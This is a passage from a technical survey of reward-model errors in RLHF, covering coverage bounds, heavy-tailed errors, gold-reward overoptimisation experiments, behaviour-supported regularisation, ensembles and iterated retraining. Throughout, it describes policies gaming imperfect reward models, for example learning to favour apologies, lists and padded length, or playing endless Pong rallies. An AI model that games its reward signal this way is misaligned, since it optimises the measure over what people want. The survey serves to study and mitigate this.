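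Best-of-64 sampling is much less exposed to errors on $S$. It draws 64 responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. However badly the reward model overrates $S$, this procedure can return a member of $S$ only if one is among the 64, which happens about 6 times in 100,000. A developer would have to draw about 693,000 responses per prompt for a member of $S$ to appear half the time. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the reference policy, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could write responses from $S$ 27% of the time at the same divergence. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can therefore face very different risks from the same error.

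Underrating responses does less harm than overrating them when the responses are rare. Suppose the responses in $S$ are one point better than all others, with $q$ at one in a million and $\beta=0.05$. Training on the true reward would produce a policy that writes responses from $S$ 99.8% of the time. A reward model that scored them the same as the rest would leave the policy unchanged, about a point worse than it could have been. Overrating can make the policy arbitrarily worse than it was before training. If the responses in $S$ score 0.69 points above the rest but are really ten points worse, the policy writes them half the time and loses five points on average. This asymmetry applies only to rare responses, because scores are relative, and underrating nearly everything a policy writes has the same effect as overrating the rest.

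### Coverage

The total cost of an imperfect reward model depends on two policies. Let $J_r$ be the objective with the true reward $r$ and $J_{\hat r}$ the objective with the reward model's scores, and let $\pi_r$ and $\hat\pi$ be the policies that maximise them. Replacing one reward with the other changes a policy's objective by the average difference between the rewards on that policy's responses. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi_r$ under $J_{\hat r}$,

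$$J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[r-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]$$

The first term measures how much the reward model underrates the ideal policy's responses, and the second measures how much it overrates the trained policy's responses. A developer can't sample from the ideal policy, and can sample from the trained policy only after training. The comparisons usually come from the reference policy instead, so a guarantee has to relate the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses to its errors on responses from the other two policies.

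Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this connection through coverage. If no response is more than $C$ times as probable under a policy $\pi$ as under the reference policy, the mean squared error on $\pi$'s responses is at most $C$ times the mean squared error on the reference policy's. Global coverage requires one finite $C$ that works for every possible policy:

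$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

For language, $C$ is too large to be useful. At least one of the $10^{470}$ possible sequences has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, and some policy always generates that sequence, so $C$ is at least $10^{470}$. Partial coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a stated KL divergence of the reference policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes this condition as a natural match for RLHF, where the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

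Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy under $J_{\hat r}$, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, since a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in score. Let $C$ now be the coverage constant for policies within that limit, and let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that

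$$J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le O\big(C\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

The theorem supports a position between the on-policy view and requiring accuracy on all responses. The reward model can be wrong about responses that no policy within the KL limit generates with appreciable probability, but that limit may be wide. With scores between $-5$ and 5 and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is a KL divergence of 200.

A large constant $C$ can also make the bound too loose to be useful. In the example where $q$ is one in a million and the error is 0.69 points, the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is less than one in two million. But the trained policy writes the overrated responses half the time, so $C$ is at least 500,000, and $C\sqrt\epsilon$ is about 350 points. The probability ratio, which also makes importance weights explode, can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, as Song and colleagues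 acknowledge.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, needs global coverage. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which the reference policy ever writes. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between those two responses' probabilities, so a policy can cut both by 90% and move that probability to the third response without raising the loss. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. In RLHF, the trainer computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so no finite score could offset the penalty for giving the third response any probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite. RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, which is why the theorem needs the bound $R'$.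 Developers can enforce such a bound by clipping the scores.

To test this reasoning, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and cut the KL divergence from 45 to 27. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. These figures are averages over three seeds, and the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. The fresh responses had no labels, so the gain probably came from keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

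RLHF may not need coverage of every policy within the KL limit. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the ideal policy alone would not be enough, since training could still lead to overrated responses elsewhere. However, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee for a fixed dataset that requires coverage of only the ideal policy. The argument is that the KL penalty bounds the probability ratio between every candidate for the best policy and the reference policy. With a small $\beta$ that bound is very loose, so the guarantee may offer little protection at any realistic number of comparisons.

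Collecting new comparisons during training improves coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) defines coverage by how much the features of responses vary under each policy, which is less demanding than a bound on every probability ratio. Under this definition, a response missing from the data can still get the right score if its features vary enough among the responses in the data. The paper studies a form of DPO that samples and labels a new batch from the current policy in each round. Each round brings the policy closer to its target, so the next batch is more informative. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, this method needs about $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons, whereas in the worst case any method that uses only the starting policy's responses needs about $C/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, these are about $5C$ and $10{,}000C$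 comparisons.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives a related result for two-stage sampling. If the reference policy has sufficient coverage, the coverage term adds to the number of samples needed instead of multiplying it. Kim and colleagues assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the target. In such well-specified cases, old comparisons would eventually give the right answer too, so the advantage of new ones is speed. Kim and colleagues also design a set of comparisons that deliberately spreads across the features. Training on it converges in two rounds regardless of the starting policy's coverage, so on-policy responses are not always the fastest choice.

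### Why RLHF often outperforms DPO

The coverage theorems offer an explanation for the common finding that RLHF produces better policies than DPO from the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is the whole explanation. They prove that the two methods have the same set of best solutions, whatever the coverage, if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds exact optima. Responses that the policy generates during training also add no information about human preferences, because their scores come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons.

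This is consistent with the coverage theorems. In the example with three responses, if the reward model can give the third response any score, it fits the comparisons equally well with a low score or an enormous one. With an enormous score, RLHF fails just as DPO does. Song and colleagues find a difference between the methods because they limit the reward model's scores but place no similar limit on DPO.

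Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using the same labelled pairs, starting model and loss throughout. Ordinary DPO trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports average win rates against human summaries over three seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. With Pythia 1.4B, ordinary DPO won 49.7% of the time and the online version won 56.1%. With Pythia 2.8B, they won 54.9% and 60.8%. Both used the same form of KL regularisation, so a difference in its form can't explain the gap.

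Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between judging and writing. If the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Two tests fit this account. On two-word summaries, where writing should be about as simple as judging, the online version won 23.2% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 21.9%. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary, judging became about as hard as writing, and the scores were 0.352 and 0.354.

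The tests don't show which explanation is right. Two-word summaries have far fewer possible wordings, so coverage improves and the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. A reward model is unlikely to learn the overlap with a summary it isn't given, so its scores would probably be of little use under either explanation.

If the true reward follows a simple rule, a reward model that learns the rule from the reference policy's responses could also score unfamiliar responses correctly. But the simplest rule that fits the comparisons may be wrong, for example if it favours longer responses.

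### When rare errors are very large

The rarer a response is, the more the reward model has to overrate it to affect the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection disappears if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the response's true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. If scores are heavy-tailed, then however large the developer makes $\beta$, all sufficiently high scores exceed the threshold $\beta\ln(1/q)$ for their rarity $q$.

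Suppose the reward model's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The reference policy then writes a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising the probability of such responses to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003. Almost all responses are the same as before, so average quality barely changes unless the rare ones are extremely good or bad. If the error instead exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

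Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value has light tails, these policies end up no more useful than the reference policy. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

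A reward model can have sizeable errors on most responses and still train a good policy, provided that the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, where $V$ is the response's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. If errors are independent of true values under the reference policy, and their tails are light enough for the best policy to exist, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't change the distribution of true values. Average quality is then the same as a perfect reward model would produce with the same $\beta$.

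Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exact except for responses with true values between $-1$ and 1, where errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Fewer than one response in a billion has a true value above 6, but about one in 800 has a true value between $-1$ and 1 and scores above 6 because of an error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields responses whose true value is at most about 1.

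Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one on a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling, to find out whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text, but Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but its probability under the Llama model was about $e^{-1340}$. With $\beta=0.05$, it would have to score 67 points above average to take half of the policy's probability.

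This is reassuring about isolated strings in these two models. But 16,000 samples provide almost no information about responses that occur once in a million samples, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues add that the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them. They also note that bounding the reward rules these policies out. A bound of a few points, however, would still permit the 0.69-point error that matters when $\beta$ is small. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

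### When the right order is enough

A reward model might avoid these problems if it ranked every response correctly, even if its scores were inaccurate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that such order consistency is sufficient. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward keeps the order, and they state that it "won't affect optimization results". They apply this to sampling-based optimisation and to contextual bandits, which involve a single choice per prompt.

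The claim is correct for best-of-$n$ sampling, and for an unrestricted policy with no KL penalty, which simply writes the best response every time.

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still teach the wrong behavior when a policy has to choose between mixtures of outcomes. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. It can guess, and be right half the time, or give a cautious answer that is partly useful. The true rewards are 0 for a wrong guess, 6 for the cautious answer and 10 for a right guess. Guessing averages 5, so the cautious answer is better. A reward model that scores these responses 0, 4 and 10 ranks them correctly, but guessing still averages 5 while the cautious answer gets only 4, so training on these scores teaches the policy to guess.

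The policy can't just write the right answer, because it doesn't know which answer is right. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this problem because the reward model scores the guesses after the policy has produced them. To rank all mixtures correctly, the scores for a prompt must equal $a\,r+c$ with a positive $a$, and even then $a$ affects training by changing the variance of the rewards and the relative weight of the KL penalty. In the example, the cautious answer's true reward is 60% of the way from the worst to the best, but the reward model places it at 40%. The reward model therefore wrongly favors guessing whenever a guess has between a 40% and a 60% chance of being right.

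Comparisons provide little information about such spacing when the gaps are large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the better response 98.2% of the time when it is 4 points better and 99.8% of the time when it is 6 points better. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take about 300 judgements of the same pair, and most pairs receive one. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, because estimates of large differences become unstable.

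Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model can also distort the spacing between scores. It predicts from a response alone whether that response will win its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. If opponents are equally likely to have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10, the three responses in the example score about $-1.60$, 0.02 and 1.57. A guess with a 55% chance of being right then has an average score of 0.14, higher than the cautious answer's 0.02, although the guess's average true reward is 5.5 and the cautious answer's is 6.

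Even where the reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, it must do so for every pair, including pairs that the reference policy almost never produces. High accuracy on pairs sampled from the reference policy is a much weaker requirement. If a set of responses has a total probability of one in a million under that policy, about two in every million sampled pairs will include a response from the set. A reward model could misrank all of those pairs and still order 99.9998% of pairs correctly.

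## Experiments with a fixed reward model

A reward model's errors on rare responses can mislead training. Measuring how often this happens with human judges would require their verdicts on thousands of responses at every stage of training, so most experiments replace the judges with a second, larger reward model.

### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the design that later studies follow. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model, treating its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised responses against a fixed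 proxy and checked whether the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score.

The main advantage of this design is scale. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of model to score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than human annotators could score.

These experiments measure how far a fitted reward model departs from the source of its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. For example, annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. A gold model also gives each response a single score, so its preferences never form cycles, and the reversals that arise when people disagree can't occur. The gold model learned from a limited set of human comparisons, so its score for a strange response is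 only a prediction. If it and the proxy both overrate the same strange responses, the experiment won't detect the error.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They used best-of-$n$ sampling, with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the starting policy's average gold score be zero. The fitted curves are

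$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\ln d)$$

The coefficients depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose both forms after trying many curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ form using data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

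The gold score declined less under optimisation when the proxy was larger. The coefficients $b$ and $b'$, which govern the decline, fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a single value of $a'$ fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

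A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. These results offer only limited reassurance about more capable policies, because the experiment covered just two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

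Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues later reproduced the general pattern with open models and found a similar trade-off. With a single reward model and 25% of labels deliberately wrong, a KL weight of 0.2 prevented the decline in gold score but made the final score considerably lower.

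### Rare responses and new kinds of response

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for the decline. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model's training data barely cover, and the model's scores stop tracking quality on those responses.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected gold score by

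$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each additional proxy point raises the gold score by two-thirds of a point. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall. The gold score did fall, so simple noise can't be the whole cause, and Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from responses outside the proxy's training distribution.

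However, the argument rules out only well-behaved noise, not the heavy-tailed or quality-dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

The best-of-$n$ results suggest that the decline doesn't require a new kind of response. The same policy wrote the candidates and the responses in the proxy's training data, but the winning candidates were rare. If the winner is the best of 60,000 candidates, a training set of 180,000 responses would contain only about three that rank as highly among answers to their own prompts. The decline therefore came from responses within the comparison distribution, but from a part of it where the proxy had almost no examples.

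Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write. If those responses caused most of the harm, reinforcement learning should do worse than best-of-$n$ at the same proxy score. It did at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. This is only weak evidence against the usual explanation, because reinforcement learning can also find good responses that sampling would miss.

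In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) kept the policy fixed. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from one reference policy, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They used the proxies to select or reweight fresh responses from the same policy, with 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. A shortage of comparisons limited the gain even though every response came from the policy that had supplied the training pairs.

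This study also proposes a rule for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true rewards, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If rewards are normally distributed and independent across responses, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

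The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so no method can achieve a higher expected reward than picking the best of those $2pM$. With $M=300{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, this limit is about 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 can't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 5%.

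In the main experiment, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy hardly distinguish the two, although the square root fit better in tests on the larger proxies with clean labels. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The fit is stronger evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the theory behind it. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, but the proxies were tested on new prompts, where they had to generalise. The researchers also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the rule may not hold for extra comparisons on the same prompts.

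### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

If the decline comes mostly from responses unlike the reward model's training data, a trainer can discourage the policy from writing them, rather than adjust the reward model to suit the policy, as off-policy correction does. A KL penalty discourages such responses only roughly, because it measures distance from the reference policy, and the reward model's training data may come from other sources. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation, which instead compares the policy's responses with the reward model's training data.

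Dai and colleagues test responses one token at a time. Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a response in the reward model's training data continues the text $s$ with the token $a$, where $s$ is the prompt and the response so far. Developers normally build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score. Dai and colleagues keep both outputs. They train one to predict the next token in the training responses, and use the comparisons to train the other to score responses. The combined model requires almost no extra computation, and it predicts held-out preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model.

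In theory, a token is unsupported if $\mu(a\mid s)=0$. A neural network never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a token counts as unsupported if its probability is below 0.0001. A response is unsupported if it contains at least one unsupported token.

The next step lowers the value of unsupported tokens. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes a token more probable if it leads to a higher score than the value function's estimate for the unfinished response. Dai and colleagues change the value of adding token $a$ to text $s$ as follows:

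$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s)>0\\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The reward model gives a score only at the final token. In the experiments, the value function's target for unsupported tokens was $-15$. Suppose an unfinished answer has an estimated value of 2, and an unsupported token would lead to a response that the reward model scores 6. Ordinary training would make that token more probable, but the new rule makes it less probable.

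Once the policy has stopped using unsupported tokens, the rule leaves the values of supported ones unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only supported tokens. The proof therefore does not show that the method protects against the reward model's errors on supported responses.

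Dai and colleagues trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters and used it to label 30,000 examples for proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model. They compared their method, behaviour-supported optimisation, with five others: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy score near a fixed limit, and two kinds of reward-model ensemble. The gold score declined with most of these. With behaviour-supported optimisation, it rose throughout training for all three proxies and ended highest. It also kept rising at KL divergences where the gold score of policies trained with a KL penalty had already declined, so the method did more than keep the policy close to its starting point.

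Dai and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They paired responses from throughout training with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. This comparison mixes two effects, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when training had already favoured responses that the proxy overrated. Accuracy on those responses could have fallen even if they had been familiar. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training with similar proxy scores.

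The training results are better evidence for the usual explanation, because discouraging unsupported tokens prevented the decline without any change to the reward model. The proxy still misranked about a quarter of pairs with supported responses, but those errors didn't make the gold score fall over this length of training.

The test can miss a response whose tokens are all ordinary, such as an answer padded with plausible sentences. It would probably also pass familiar phrases that the reward model has learned to overrate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that learned during its own training, before the policy had changed, to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then exploited this error. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that unfamiliar prompts may need separate treatment.

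*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for outliers among whole responses. Its reward model compresses each response into features meant to keep only the information relevant to preferences. The method then flags responses that lie unusually far from the rest, given how much each feature normally varies. In principle, this could catch an answer that is unusual overall even though each of its tokens is ordinary.

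### Reward-model ensembles

Another way to detect unfamiliar responses is to train several reward models and check whether their scores differ. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score an off-topic answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at $-1$, while all five score a decent answer at 1. The mean ranks the off-topic answer higher, by 1.4 to 1. The minimum gives the off-topic answer $-1$, and the mean minus half the variance gives it 0.68, so both rank the decent answer higher.

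In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules prevented any decline in the gold score, even with 25% of labels wrong. At that error rate, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. The cautious rules may have worked better in best-of-$n$ sampling because the ensemble members make different mistakes on rare responses from the starting policy, but more similar mistakes on the new kinds of response that reinforcement learning can reach. The experiment can't confirm this, because reinforcement learning also reached much larger KL divergences than best-of-$n$ sampling did.

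In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons labelled by people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of which response a reward model will select.

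Each model's scores for a prompt can differ from another's by an arbitrary constant, so a minimum or median across models means little. The researchers therefore added a small penalty to the loss to pull the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. With the largest of these reward models and best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat those from the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also had the fewest declines in score under a larger "gold" reward model trained on the same human data. Overoptimisation appeared greater when measured with a separate language model not trained on those data, which suggests that a gold model can understate the problem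 if it makes the same mistakes as the proxy.

Even the most varied ensembles had biases that the policy could exploit. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, yet the reward models had somehow learned to favour them. Summaries also doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, so this error began as a real pattern in familiar responses, and training extended it to lengths that the data didn't cover. The two causes of decline can therefore operate together, and comparing outputs before and after training can't fully separate them.

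Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses this limitation mathematically. Averaging tends to cancel errors that differ between members, but the policy can still exploit errors they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 2 for one member and 1.2 for the average of five, and adding more members never brings it below 1.

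*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensemble methods that save computation by giving one shared network several scoring layers, or by training small add-on modules for a common base model. The members of these ensembles also share their pretraining, which made ensembles less useful in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Using separate language models as evaluators doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school-level maths problems and rewarded it based on the judgements of several language models. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could measure accuracy without a gold model. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator.

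## Experiments that retrain the reward model on the policy's own responses

Ensembles and KL penalties limit the damage from a reward model's errors but don't correct them. Retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses might, because those responses include the ones that score well because of the errors. However, someone or something must still judge whether each new response is good, and the source of those judgements largely determines what the reward model can learn.

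### Fresh judgements of fresh responses

The most direct way to retrain a reward model on the policy's own responses is to have people compare new responses as the policy changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless rallies. For the chat version of Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the responses.

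Researchers also call this form of online RLHF iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with introducing it to fix a reward model that was unreliable at high scores, where it had few comparisons. They describe the practice as widespread in industry. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* points out that it makes the system much more complicated and that keeping the labels accurate over a long period takes a lot of work.

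Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeatedly retraining the reward model eliminates overoptimisation. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. They then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They set the KL weight to 0.0001, low enough to let the policy move far from its starting point.

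Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar divergences as long as each policy restarted from the reference policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

One experiment separates the effect of on-policy responses from the effect of more data. A fourth-round reward model fitted only to the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was also fitted to 1,000. The policies trained with the two models both started from the reference policy, so the main difference was which policy had written the compared responses. This is more direct evidence for fitting the reward model to later policies than the reweighting experiments by Ackermann and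 colleagues, in which the weights barely changed the fit.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy's responses grew closer to those in the reward model's training data, then diverged as the responses moved further from that data. New comparisons therefore made the reward model reliable on a wider range of responses, but the policy could still produce responses outside that range.

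Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the newest set. When the researchers kept the training set the same size and sampled from all rounds, the reward model did only slightly better than one fitted to the newest comparisons, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data.

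This result also bears on the objection that a reward model fitted only to recent responses may stop giving low scores to bad responses the policy used to write. If a policy has stopped writing insults, comparisons of its new responses contain none, so nothing in the loss keeps an insult's score low, and the policy could start writing them again. This kind of forgetting had a fair chance of appearing in the experiment, because each policy restarted from the reference policy, whose responses were no longer in the newest comparisons. Yet with the amount of data held equal, leaving out the old comparisons lowered the average score only slightly. A rare but serious failure could still have returned without much effect on that average.

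Pooling has its own drawback if the reward model is misspecified. In the earlier example with three lengths of answer, the best fits for the two policies have equal and opposite slopes, so an equal mixture of the two sets of comparisons has a best fit with a slope of zero. The reward model then scores every length equally, and training changes nothing. Pooling prevents the swing from long answers to short ones, but the reward model still doesn't learn that medium answers are best. The success of pooling in the experiments suggests that a shortage of comparisons mattered more there than this kind of compromise. When people's preferences conflict, pooling also changes which response ranks first, but experiments with a single gold model can't reproduce that effect.

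Wolf and colleagues tried combining the successive reward models instead of their data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights did no better overall than using the newest model alone. By the fourth round with 160 million parameters, using their average or minimum score came close to the results of pooling the data.

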